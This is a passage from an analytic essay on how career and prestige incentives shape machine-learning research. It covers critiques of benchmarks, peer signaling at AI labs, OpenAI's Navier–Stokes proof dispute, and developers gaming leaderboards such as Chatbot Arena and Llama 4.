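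The difference between fields is the more interesting result, and chance alone is unlikely to explain it. If exactly three of the eight people felt the pressure regardless of field, there would be 56 equally likely ways to pick the three, and only one would consist of the three language researchers. But a sample of three gives almost no evidence of how common the pressure is. If only half of all language researchers felt it, all three people in a random sample would still report it one time in eight.

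The sample wasn't random, either. Sadeghi recruited through one university department and acquaintances, and he knew some of the participants. He is a language researcher who regularly consults leaderboards, and he did all the interviewing and coding himself. The interviews record what people said about pressure, not what they did in response to it. Sadeghi and colleagues acknowledge that eight interviews can't support general claims.

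Even if we take the language researchers at their word, they describe only a duty to compare their methods with the best, not to beat them. A paper can lose the comparison and still earn credit for something else. One of the three looked for topics that leaderboards cover badly, since that is where new research comes from. The interviews support a modest version of premise 2, in which papers earn credit for comparable results in fields whose reviewers ask for them.

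### What the scores leave out

Lotfi and colleagues believe that this system excludes ideas the field will later need. They borrow the biological term exaptation for something that develops for one purpose and proves decisive for another, as when jaw bones became part of the mammalian ear. Graphics cards, developed to draw images quickly, later made it practical to train large neural networks. The LSTM, a network for sequences such as speech, appeared in 1997 and attracted little notice for years while other methods led the benchmarks, but it later powered voice assistants. An idea can find such a later use only if somebody keeps working on it while its scores are poor. They call the loss of such ideas an "exaptation tax."

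Critics argue that competing for small gains on shared tests favors groups with large computers and engineering teams, which discourages others from taking part. They also say that a researcher with an unusual approach must develop the idea and also match the score of a standard method that others have tuned for years, and that a benchmark can include only what people already know is important.

Kitcher's chemists spread themselves sensibly across methods because each wanted a prize that could be won only by finding the structure, and a neglected method gave each of them a good chance of doing so. Benchmarks, however, also give researchers credit for small steps along the way. A researcher who improves the leading method by half a point this year gets a publication, while one who spends ten years on a method that scores badly may get nothing until the end. A student who needs a job in three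 years can't wait that long, even if the neglected method is more promising for the field.

The paper's most important argument for the behavior of chatbots is about researchers' newer goals, such as making models safe and getting them to act in line with people's values. Whether a model meets these goals depends partly on standards that people have to work out and agree on, unlike whether a photograph contains a bird. For older tasks, decades of experience suggest that better scores went with real progress. Lotfi and colleagues argue that the field has no such experience with scores for safety, such as how often a model refuses requests. If such a score starts to earn credit before anyone has shown what it measures, researchers may all start improving the wrong thing.

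Their proposed reforms would keep benchmarks but add other ways to earn credit. A conference could rank submissions separately for novelty and performance and accept the best from each list. It could choose by lottery among nearly equal papers that meet a certain standard of quality. Funders could support exploratory work for a limited time and review the results later. Conferences could also welcome criticism of benchmarks as research and let authors cite the best peer reviews as scholarly contributions. These reforms fit the example of the researcher who divides ten hours between a score and honesty checks, because they raise the reward for the neglected task without asking anyone to care less about recognition.

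The diagnosis is hard to test, and I consider it a reasonable worry at most. Lotfi and colleagues admit that nobody can observe an innovation that never happened, and all their examples are of ideas that eventually succeeded. Methods that beat neural networks around 2000 may have been the better choice for the computers and datasets of the time, in which case researchers got the right answer to their question from the benchmarks. Lotfi and colleagues compare their case to conservation, where we protect species without knowing which will prove essential. They also cite research showing that the range of topics in AI has stopped widening, though they accept that the cost of computing and the influence of industry contribute to this.

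### Why competition on benchmarks worked anyway

The statistician David Donoho has made the best-known case for the system. *Pre-read*, a reading note for a university course, quotes his view that the common task framework is the machine learning idea that statistics students most need and aren't taught. In a 2024 essay, he credited machine learning's rapid progress to what he called frictionless reproducibility, in which researchers share their data and code and compete on common challenges. Anyone can then rerun a rival's method and build on it the same week.

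In Heesen's model, scientists cut corners because reviewers can't tell which results will hold up. A shared test bears directly on this problem because it makes one kind of checking very easy. Benjamin Recht, another defender of the method, was less flattering in his reply to Donoho. Lotfi and colleagues report that he likened machine learning to a huge genetic algorithm that selects goals where step-by-step improvement is possible and leaves out the rest.

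Scores that are easy to check are of little use if everybody has overfitted to the same test, that is, tuned their models to its accidental features. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), by Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, tested for this with new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a smaller collection of tiny pictures, built by following the original procedures as closely as possible. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new ImageNet images and 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 images, but the models that had done better on the old images generally did better on the new ones too, and by larger margins. If the progress had come from overfitting, as Goodhart's law would lead us to expect after years of competition on test images that anyone could download, those models should have had little or no advantage on the new images.

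In *the emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an article for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt writes that model rankings mostly carry over from one dataset to another, even though the scores don't. Researchers built ImageNot, a dataset the same size as ImageNet but otherwise as different from it as they could make it. When they trained the important models of the ImageNet years on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet. Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" because researchers ignored the statistical advice to lock test data away, and the rankings still held up.

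For image classification, then, the people who earned credit for leading a benchmark had usually found better methods. The position paper *Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026) is more pessimistic, and cites studies in which the winner depended on the choice of test set or in which random variation between training runs was much larger than the reported gains. Both findings can be true, because large differences between models may persist across datasets while small ones do not, and a researcher who needs a publication will often have only a small one to report. Stable rankings also do not answer the argument of Lotfi and colleagues, since a ranking can only compare methods that researchers have continued to develop.

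Hardt thinks language models have undermined much of what made the old rankings reliable. Competitors on ImageNet all trained on the same images, but developers of language models train on enormous collections of internet text, and outsiders can't tell how much of it resembles the test. A model may therefore come first because its training data prepared it better for the test. Hardt suggests giving every model the same additional training on the task before testing it.

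Combining many tasks into a single ranking causes a different problem, which is that adding a model can reorder the others. Suppose models A and B are ranked by their average place across five tasks. If A beats B on three tasks and loses on two, A leads with an average of 1.4 to B's 1.6. If a weaker model, C, is then added and comes last on the three tasks that A wins and between B and A on the other two, A's average worsens to 1.8 while B's stays at 1.6. B now leads, although neither A nor B has changed. Hardt argues that a benchmark can't cover more varied tasks without some of this instability.

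He is also doubtful about using models to judge other models, because they favor their own answers. Statistical methods can correct for some of this bias, but when the model under test is at least as good as the judge, even the best correction reduces the number of human labels needed by at most half. Making the test harder as models improve is not enough either, because Hardt's group has proved that progress on such benchmarks can stall after a few rounds.

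In the October 2026 article in Quanta Magazine, Hardt argues that benchmarks are fundamentally broken but can be repaired. His most concrete repair, preparing every model equally for the test, would change who gets credit as well as how accurate the rankings are. A laboratory that now ranks higher because it prepares its model thoroughly would lose that advantage, so it would have little reason to volunteer its model. If it keeps the model's weights private, outsiders would also need its cooperation to retrain the model.

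## What researchers signal to one another: launches, online attention and famous problems

The evidence that researchers earn credit for comparable results comes mostly from people who publish, but many of those who decide how to reward the best-known chatbots work at companies that publish little. If these researchers have no other way to show their peers what they have done, premise 2 may fail for the models that most people use.

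### Would a researcher do it anonymously?

Peer signaling means choosing or publicizing work partly to show other researchers one's ability. It is easy to confuse with direct reward, where a researcher chooses a project because the company pays for it, and with imitation, where a researcher copies what successful laboratories do. To tell them apart, it helps to ask whether the researcher would still choose the project if no peer could ever learn who had done it.

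Suppose a researcher has six months to get a chatbot either to admit when it doesn't know somebody's birthday or to solve a famous mathematical problem, and chooses the famous problem. Whether they would make the same choice if the work were published anonymously depends on their motive. If they wanted a bonus, they would, because the manager who pays it would still know who did the work. They would also do so if they were copying a rival laboratory. But if they wanted to impress other researchers, they would no longer have that reason to prefer the famous problem and might switch to the birthday one.

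Solving a famous problem is impressive because so few people can do it. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 researchers are outstanding. If 20% of the outstanding researchers and 1% of the others could solve the problem, 29 people could solve it, and 20 of them would be outstanding. Someone who solves it therefore has a 69% chance of being outstanding. If 90% of the outstanding researchers and 80% of the others could fix the birthdays, someone who fixes them has an 11% chance of being outstanding, barely above the 10% for researchers overall. The birthday work may matter more to users, but peers learn almost nothing from it about who did it.

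The motives overlap. A company may pay a well-known researcher a large bonus to keep rivals from hiring them, and the bonus then depends on what peers think of that researcher.

### Credit without papers

Calvin French-Owen spent about a year as an engineer at OpenAI and helped launch its coding agent, Codex. In *Reflections on OpenAI* (July 2025), he described how projects started there. The head of Codex told him to think of each researcher as a "mini-executive" with their own plans. Most research began when somebody got a researcher hooked on a problem, and researchers tended not to work on problems that seemed boring or already solved. The company promoted leaders mostly for having good ideas and carrying them out.

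Researchers need this freedom to steer training toward whatever earns credit. But a researcher fascinated by a puzzle would happily work on it anonymously, so French-Owen's account is better evidence of curiosity than of signaling. Bourdieu would add that curiosity and signaling are hard to separate, since researchers learn from their peers which problems are interesting.

French-Owen couldn't tell outsiders in any detail what he was working on. But the company had about 3,000 employees, who communicated almost entirely on Slack, and three or four prototypes of Codex were circulating internally before the launch. A researcher there can earn credit from many colleagues without publishing anything.

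The company also paid a lot of attention to Twitter, and a friend of French-Owen's joked that it ran on "twitter vibes." French-Owen thought this might be reasonable for a company with a consumer product, and considered the vibes as important as usage data. The attention to Twitter could reflect peer signaling, or just an interest in customers, since many of the people posting about ChatGPT are its customers. His account is also one engineer's view, mostly from the product side, of a company that was changing quickly.

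Being publicly credited with a role in a well-known system can give researchers some of the outside recognition that a paper would. In *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, Nolan (2026) identifies departing researchers by the systems they built: Noam Shazeer, who went to OpenAI, was a co-lead of Google's Gemini models, and David Silver, whose new company raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round, was behind the Go-playing program AlphaGo. Potential employers can see what these researchers led, even if the laboratory never explains how the system works. This probably favors leaders, since a launch brings recognition to fewer people than a paper with a full list of authors.

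Google DeepMind's limits on publication are the closest real example of the thought experiment. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the lab had introduced tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. Work that might reveal commercially valuable techniques or weaknesses in a product had become harder to publish. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing. If its researchers cared about recognition from outside peers, we would expect some to leave.

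Many people did leave DeepMind. Zeki Data, which tracks AI researchers and engineers from public information, estimates that DeepMind hired about twelve of them for each one it lost in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's founder links the decline to the publication rules. But current and former staff also told Nolan about cash offers from rivals, stock in companies about to go public, low morale and the shift from open-ended science to products. Of those who left in the past year, 14% went to OpenAI, which French-Owen called very secretive, so those people probably weren't looking mainly for freedom to publish.

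The limit on papers about product weaknesses may affect chatbot behavior more than the departures do. A researcher who shows that a company's chatbot invents birthdays may get outside credit late or never, while the leader of a successful launch gets it immediately.

### What online attention is worth

Researchers who publish can gain credit when a popular account shares their work. In the position paper *AI/ML Influencers Have a Place in the Academic Process*, Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024) studied the X (formerly Twitter) accounts of AK and Aran Komatsuzaki, who regularly share new machine learning papers. The team paired each shared paper with an unshared one that matched it on nine characteristics, including year, conference or journal, topic and author standing.

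| Account | Shared papers matched | Median citations, shared | Median citations, unshared |
|---|---|---|---|
| AK | 6,890 | 24 | 14 |
| Komatsuzaki | 955 | 31 | 12 |

The two might be good at spotting papers that would have been popular anyway. To check, Weissburg and colleagues compared peer reviewers' scores for the 939 of 7,222 pairs where they could find them, and saw no significant difference between shared and unshared papers.

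They also used the review scores to correct for hidden differences in quality. Before the correction, shared papers were 19 percentage points more likely to be in the top half for citations. The method assumes that sharing can't affect reviewers, so any gap in review scores must reflect other differences between the papers, and it subtracts that gap from the citation gap. For example, if shared papers were 3 points more likely to be in the top half for review scores, the method would attribute the remaining 16 points to sharing. The actual correction reduced the estimates but left all of them above zero. The effect was smaller for reaching the top tenth than the top half.

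This method assumes that whatever else makes a paper popular affects its citations and its reviews equally. Excitement about a famous laboratory might affect citations much more than reviews, and the nine characteristics don't include the authors' employer. Reviewers may also have seen the posts, since half appeared within a day of the paper. Weissburg and colleagues mention randomized trials by other researchers that found no significant link between tweets and citations. Sharing probably brings machine learning papers some extra citations, though fewer than the medians suggest.

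If so, credit depends on both how good a result is and whether peers see it, because papers with similar review scores received quite different amounts of credit. The study doesn't show that anyone chose a project hoping AK would share it.

Citations can lead to jobs. Schneier's *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* describes a 2025 analysis of nearly seven million papers. According to its model, highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry the following year than ten-year veterans with average citations. The two groups differ in both career length and citations, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from citations.

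### From the Olympiad to Navier–Stokes

Famous mathematical problems attract attention even from people who can't follow the solutions, because they know the problems are hard. In July 2025, OpenAI and then Google DeepMind announced that unreleased models had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students, which was enough for an unofficial gold medal. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI called it a "moon landing moment."

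The mathematician Emily Riehl (2025), in *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed*, called AI's improvement on the Olympiad dramatic, since publicly available models had failed to solve a single problem completely. But she noted that models often produce several solutions and submit the best, which is like letting a group of students confer. The Olympiad's president said his organization couldn't validate the companies' methods, including how much computing power they had used or whether people had helped.

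A year later, the companies were competing over research problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and people use them to design aircraft and forecast the weather. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out smooth to reach infinite speed in a finite time, which mathematicians call blowup. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a $1 million prize for the answer. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a proof that blowup can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

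OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the company's account of how it reached a proof. On September 1, its researchers heard rumors that somebody had solved two of the Clay Institute's prize problems. Inspired by the rumors and a new model's rapid improvement, they set AI agents to work on all the open prize problems and a few others. After about 50 hours, the agents solved a version of the problem for the Euler equations, which leave out the fluid's internal friction. OpenAI then concentrated on Navier–Stokes, and a group of roughly 10,000 agents had the proof 88 hours after the start.

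The rumors turned out to be about Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) gives Buckmaster's account. The pair proved blowup for the Euler equations under a smooth force on August 15, using an approach developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Buckmaster knew of almost nobody else using it, so when he heard that OpenAI's proof also involved a force, he took this as "a bright red flag." He had been putting drafts into Codex throughout the project. He says he asked OpenAI whether its model had been trained on them and got no answer.

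Buckmaster also alleges that Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics research, twice pushed to have Alpöge removed as an author. According to Buckmaster, when he said he might go public, someone from OpenAI asked why he would ruin his career. Bubeck calls the allegations "false and inflammatory" and denies using the pair's prompts or proofs to prompt OpenAI's models.

OpenAI says it approached the two mathematicians to offer a joint announcement recognizing their priority, and that neither its researchers nor its agents saw their work before the pair released it. It also says its own Euler result is different because it involves no outside force. The company can't rule out that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely. Buckmaster says he isn't accusing anyone and doesn't know whether OpenAI used his data, but he has called for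 an independent investigation. He and Alpöge announced their results 12 hours before OpenAI did, according to Quanta Magazine.

### What the rumor can tell us about motive

The two sides agree that OpenAI started after hearing that others had succeeded. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote, "We were curious if ours could do it too." If the company had only wanted the answer, it would have had a reason to wait once it heard that somebody else had it. Strevens similarly defended the priority rule by arguing that repeating a discovery adds little.

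Rivalry would explain why the rumor had the opposite effect, but so would two less competitive motives. News that somebody has solved a problem suggests that it is easier than people thought, and so worth trying. A problem whose solution is unpublished is also an unusually good test of a model, because the model can't have found the answer in its training text. OpenAI describes the project as an evaluation of its new model.

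The thought experiment also applies to OpenAI, whose representatives estimated that a similar effort would have cost a customer $15 million. The company might have paid for some of this work as a private test, but it says it released the result to report on the progress of its models, which it couldn't do anonymously. It doesn't intend to claim the prize and says it was willing to recognize the pair's priority, but people would still learn that its model had solved the problem.

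This is reasonable evidence that OpenAI wanted recognition for its models. It is much weaker evidence about its researchers' careers, because a company also wants recognition from customers and investors. Nobody could have privately put 10,000 agents on a problem to advance their own career, and when agents find the proof, it is weaker evidence of the ability of the people who launched them.

The mathematician Terence Tao worried that mathematicians may stop sharing promising ideas, because a rumor can now set off a massive AI effort to finish a problem first. Researchers would then hide their work to protect their credit, much as companies do to protect their products.

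### How companies choose and announce results

Mathematicians had objected to the companies' methods before this dispute. In the June 2026 *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, Alper, Barany and colleagues complained that companies announce results in press releases timed for the market, often without the information needed to evaluate them. They also feared that researchers would start choosing questions because a machine can answer them, whether or not experts consider them important. The International Mathematical Union endorsed the declaration.

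Two months later, OpenAI announced ten more results and said the problems had seen no progress for at least a decade. In *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, Howlett (2026) reports that two of the most exciting proofs relied on recent ideas from other mathematicians. One of those mathematicians, Steven Miller, accused the company of effectively plagiarizing his work, and OpenAI corrected the wording of its announcement. Another mathematician, Francesco Fournier-Facio, thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to give credit in the paper, and blamed the exaggeration on the company's "big PR machine." If he is right, the researchers tried to share credit while their employer claimed too much of it, the opposite of what we would expect from the career claim.

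The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noticed that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had tried without success. We would judge a model very differently if it had solved ten problems out of twelve rather than ten out of a thousand. A much larger release in October made the success rate easier to judge. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 major open problems and published results on 372, of which 63% were full solutions. The model therefore solved about 6% of the problems completely, which is impressive, but a list of successes alone would have made it look even better. OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the results, although it said it had drawn on advice from an independent group of mathematicians.

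### Reasons to choose mathematics without an audience

AI laboratories would have good reasons to work on mathematics even without public attention. Software such as Lean can check every step of a proof written in a suitable language, so developers can test a model on problems whose answers they don't know. Alper and colleagues, who are critical of the companies' publicity, say that automatic checking is what currently makes mathematics attractive to AI developers. It can provide almost unlimited feedback for training, and developers hope that the skills carry over to other kinds of reasoning. The results are also valuable, since mathematicians had wanted to know about blowup for decades.

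These reasons explain the choice of mathematics better than the choice of famous problems. Lean can check a proof about an obscure object just as well, and the feedback is just as useful for training. Still, a famous problem is a convenient test even in private, because experts' long failure to solve it shows that it is hard. The October release looks less like a search for prestige, since only 90 of its 372 problems appeared on an AI-ranked list of the 500 most important open problems.

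To judge whether career incentives explain the work on famous problems, it would help to know who proposed the problems and what they gave up to work on them. If researchers asked for the problems while managers wanted a more honest chatbot, signaling would be a plausible explanation. If managers chose the problems for publicity and assigned researchers who would rather have worked on something else, the announcement would be evidence about the company's marketing instead. Even if researchers were signaling, setting a finished model to work on a famous problem doesn't change how it answers a question about somebody's birthday. The pursuit of prestige affects that answer only if it also leads developers to change the training.

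## How competition for rank pulls training toward the test

Premise 3 of the career claim is that researchers who want credit favor evaluations, data and rewards that produce results their peers can see, such as a high rank on a leaderboard. Developers can achieve a high rank in several ways, which range from changing the model a great deal to not changing it at all.

### Three ways to raise a score

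Suppose a benchmark asks for the birthdays of 1,000 little-known scientists and counts only correct dates. A developer could add those questions and their answers to the training data. The model would then score almost perfectly without knowing anyone else's birthday. Researchers consider this cheating when it is deliberate, but it can also happen by accident because developers collect so much text from the internet that it may include the test.

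Training on the test task, which researchers also call benchmaxxing, means preparing a model for the kind of question a benchmark asks, without using the test questions themselves. Benchmark rules often don't forbid it. If a benchmark asks for people's birthdays, a developer might collect 50,000 other people's birthdays, write questions in the benchmark's format and reward the model for always giving a date. The model may learn some true dates this way, but it may also learn never to answer "I don't know", and it would carry that habit into conversations with users.

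A developer could also submit twenty versions of the model and publish only the best score. Scores are noisy, so some versions will score higher by chance, and picking the best can raise the published score without changing any of the models.

To see how much luck can add, suppose every version has a true score of 1,200, but chance moves each measured score up or down by 10 points with equal probability. A single submission scores 1,200 on average. If the developer submits two, both score low one time in four, so the better score is 1,210 three times out of four and 1,190 otherwise, for an average of 1,205.

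Real errors are closer to a bell curve. The next table assumes one with a standard deviation of 10 points, which gives a 95% margin of error of about 20 points either way.

| Equally good versions submitted | Expected best score | Gain from luck |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 | 0 |
| 2 | 1,206 | 6 |
| 5 | 1,212 | 12 |
| 10 | 1,215 | 15 |
| 27 | 1,220 | 20 |
| 50 | 1,222 | 22 |

The first few extra versions help most. If the evaluator tested the chosen version again, the expected gain would disappear, because the version was lucky rather than better.

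### Private testing at Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where anyone can type a question, read answers from two unnamed AI models and vote for the better one. The operators turn these votes into scores using the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength and predicts that one of strength a will beat one of strength b with probability a/(a + b). On Arena's scale, an AI model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the time.

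*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of about two million of these contests, covering 243 models. Eight of the paper's thirteen authors worked at Cohere, a company that competes on the leaderboard. The paper found that some companies were testing many unreleased models under anonymous labels and could choose which scores to make public. Between January and March 2025, Meta tested 27 such models and Google tested 10. The paper found none from academic laboratories on the main leaderboard. It found another 16 from Meta on Arena's separate leaderboard for models that handle images.

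To measure the advantage, Cohere submitted the same model twice without telling the operators. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena correctly pointed out in a published reply that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was within the expected noise. Two identical models would differ by at least this much about a quarter of the time. But a company that can choose which score to publish benefits from this noise, so the reply doesn't answer the objection.

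The two sides also disagree about how large the benefit is. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but their paper gives inconsistent results, with a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena replied that the researchers had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily. It calculated that a company would gain about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that the gain would shrink to nothing as new users voted. Those 11 points are half the gain in the table above, as we would expect if the typical error were 5 points rather than 10.

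Arena's calculation is more convincing if the versions differ only by luck, but a developer's final candidates usually differ in other ways. Cohere also submitted two different versions of a larger model, both of which had done well in its internal tests. They scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Arena argues that a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. This is reasonable if Arena's voters want what other users want, but otherwise a company that releases the winner lets an unrepresentative group choose how its chatbot behaves.

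### Learning from the voters' questions

Companies also receive data from these tests, because they see the questions users ask their models. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data, Google 19.2%, and the 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, a combined 29.7%. Arena objected to a claim that open models had only 8.8%, and put their share at 40.9%. Most of this disagreement is about definitions, since the 8.8% figure covers only fully open-source models. Adding the open-weight models brings Singh and colleagues' own estimate to 38.6%.

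The questions are useful for training because users repeat themselves. About 7% of the questions from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January. The voters also have particular interests. One sample of 33,000 conversations included dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer.

Singh and colleagues tested how much a developer could gain by training on such data. They fine-tuned three copies of the same model for the same number of steps, changing only the share of training examples that came from Arena. Each version then answered ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena users, and a language model compared the answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B, an older Meta model. The researchers also tested each version on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

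| Share of training examples from Arena | Wins on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The model's win rate more than doubled, while its general knowledge stayed about the same or declined slightly. Arena objected that no humans voted in the experiment, so it doesn't show that a model would rise as much on the real leaderboard. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its rankings correlate closely with those from human votes, but that correlation may not hold for a model trained on this kind of question. Still, the experiment shows that training on the test task can change which answers a model gives without making it more knowledgeable. Singh and colleagues think companies probably use the data this way, though they did not observe any company doing so.

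They recommended that Arena publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit each company to about three versions at a time. As of April 2026, Arena's official policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still let companies test several unreleased versions and withdraw them. If a company tested a model privately, Arena now marks the model's score as preliminary until enough new people have voted after its release. This should remove most of the gain from luck. But Arena shares conversations from the private tests with companies to help them improve their models, so they can still train on the voters' questions.

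### Llama 4

The 27 private models that Singh and colleagues counted came before Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025. Meta let people download two models, Scout and Maverick. In the launch announcement, quoted by Willison, Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, advertised a leaderboard score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version" of Maverick. This was not the version people could download.

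Arena had no specific rule against customized models. According to heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, Meta had correctly labeled its entry "Experimental," but didn't say that the result didn't apply to the free model. Within days, Arena's operators wrote in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference." They promised to change their rules, added the downloadable Maverick to the site and released more than 2,000 of the contests. The Decoder (2025) reported that the experimental model's answers in these contests were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, a style that can attract votes whether or not the content is better.

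A more serious accusation came from an anonymous post on a Chinese website, by someone who claimed to have resigned from Meta. The post alleged that company leaders had suggested mixing test questions into post-training because the model was far behind its open rivals, according to Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations*. Nobody has confirmed this. Al-Dahle called claims that Meta had trained on test sets "simply not true," according to ITPro's *Meta executive denies hyping up Llama 4 benchmark scores*.

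Later that month, in the interview *Mark Zuckerberg — AI will write most Meta code in 18 months*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel told Meta's chief executive that Maverick was in 35th place on the leaderboard. Zuckerberg replied that it had been "relatively easy" for his team to tune a version that could be "way at the top," and that the released model had no such tuning. He also said that trying too hard to do well on this kind of test had "led us astray," because it had not produced the best product or the most usage.

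In January 2026, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the team had "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results," according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. In the same interview, summarized in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, he said that Zuckerberg "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved" and sidelined the whole generative AI organization. LeCun had had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the first Llama, and he was leaving to start a company based on a different approach. But his description fits other reporting. *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Meta itself admitted using specialized, unreleased versions to raise its scores.

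On this evidence, Meta trained a version for the test task and publicized that version's score, but the claim that it trained on test questions remains unproven. The episode supports the part of premise 3 about evaluation, since the team put effort into an entry whose main use was to rank highly. It is weaker evidence that ranking affects the behavior users see, because if Zuckerberg is right, people who downloaded Maverick got a model without that tuning. His remark about being led astray is better evidence of an effect on users, because it suggests that Meta had earlier made some of its products worse by chasing scores.

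The accounts don't show whether the researchers were seeking credit. LeCun complained that the product teams had ignored his researchers' new ideas in favor of what was "essentially safe and proven." The anonymous post, if genuine, describes pressure from managers. Both suggest that the company was worried about falling behind, though the people under that pressure would also have gained credit from a successful launch.

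### Why the competition doesn't settle

Companies might train toward the test even if they would all prefer to stop. Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026) studied this in *Leaderboard Incentives* with a game in which each developer has a model of a certain underlying ability and can raise its benchmark score through extra preparation that doesn't increase that ability. A developer's payoff is the reward for its place in the ranking, which might be users, attention or reputation, minus the cost of its effort.

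Suppose that developer A's model would score 70 without preparation and developer B's would score 68. Each unit of effort adds one point. First place is worth 5 units of effort, and second place is worth nothing. Effort comes in whole units, and A wins ties. The table shows what happens if the developers take turns choosing their best response to each other's effort.

| What happens | A's effort | B's effort | A's score | B's score | A's payoff | B's payoff |
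|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither prepares | 0 | 0 | 70 | 68 | 5 | 0 |
| B overtakes | 0 | 3 | 70 | 71 | 0 | 2 |
| A draws level and wins the tie | 1 | 3 | 71 | 71 | 4 | −3 |
| B overtakes again | 1 | 4 | 71 | 72 | −1 | 1 |
| A draws level again | 2 | 4 | 72 | 72 | 3 | −4 |
| B gives up | 2 | 0 | 72 | 68 | 3 | 0 |
| A stops preparing | 0 | 0 | 70 | 68 | 5 | 0 |

B gives up because overtaking a third time would take 5 units, as much as first place is worth. A then has no reason to keep preparing, but once A stops, B can gain by starting again. The game has no pure-strategy Nash equilibrium, meaning that whatever definite choices the two developers make, at least one could do better by changing only its own.

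Chen and colleagues prove that a leaderboard has no stable outcome whenever some developer can overtake the one above for less than the extra reward. In any stable outcome, the developer in last place would gain nothing from preparing for the test, so it wouldn't prepare. The developer above it would then be safe without preparing, so it wouldn't prepare either, and so on up to first place. A stable outcome therefore requires that nobody prepares, and it can last only if no developer would gain by overtaking another. The models would then be in the right order, so by this reasoning a leaderboard won't settle on a wrong ranking.

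The result applies only when each developer chooses a definite amount of effort. If the developers in our example could choose at random, and in any amount, the game would have a stable pattern. Each would do nothing 40% of the time. Otherwise, A would spend up to 3 units and B would spend between 2 and 5. The weaker model would come first 42% of the time, so a user who relied on the leaderboard would do only a little better than by tossing a coin. Together, the developers would spend an average of 3 units competing for a prize worth 5.

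Changes at the top of Arena have sometimes resembled the pattern in the table. Singh and colleagues note that Google took first place on November 14, 2024, OpenAI took it on November 20, and Google took it back the next day. They doubt that a company could build a better model so quickly, and suspect that it already had several versions in testing. This is plausible, though companies that regularly produce genuinely better models could also trade places.

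The temptation to overtake depends on how much more the higher place is worth. If second place were worth 4 units in our example and first place 5, B would gain only 1 unit by overtaking, so it wouldn't try. Hill and Stein found a gap of about this size in structural biology, where teams that lost a race received about 20% fewer citations than the winners. Credit for the state of the art is probably more concentrated, since only one model can hold the record. Chen and colleagues expect the problem to be worst when scores are close together, either because a test has become easy for every leading model or is still too hard for all of them.

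### Giving every model the same preparation

Their remedy is tune-before-test, Hardt's proposal that the evaluator give every model the same additional training on the task before testing it. This reduces the advantage of developers that have already prepared. It also makes further preparation less productive, because a model usually learns more from the first examples of a task than from later ones. Suppose that after this training A's model scores 85 and B's scores 83, and that each further point takes 4 units. B would have to use more than 8 units to win a prize worth 5, so it does better not to prepare further.

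Chen and colleagues estimated the effect with Qwen2.5, a family of Alibaba models of different sizes. They trained the models on Winogrande, a set of puzzles about which person or thing a pronoun refers to, and fitted a curve to each model's progress. Without tune-before-test, one model needed only 18 extra training steps to overtake the next. After every model had received 3,000 steps, a developer would have needed at least 384,668 more steps to change the ranking, or about three million examples at eight per step.

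Chen and colleagues estimated the 384,668 steps from fitted curves, without running them. When a curve is almost flat, a small error in it can greatly change the number of steps at which it reaches a given score. The estimate also comes from one benchmark and a family of closely related models, and it uses model size as a proxy for ability. But the increase from 18 steps is so large that the true figure could be many times smaller and still deter most developers.

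The theory makes stricter assumptions. It assumes that models can be ranked by ability, and that a more able model scores higher than a less able one after the same preparation. Additional preparation must help less and less, and catching up must not become easier for a weaker model as the target score rises. The theory also assumes that developers know one another's abilities and that chance doesn't affect the scores. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that real competition is noisier and less certain. They add that tune-before-test requires computing power from the evaluator and may make it harder to distinguish what a model can already do from how quickly it learns.

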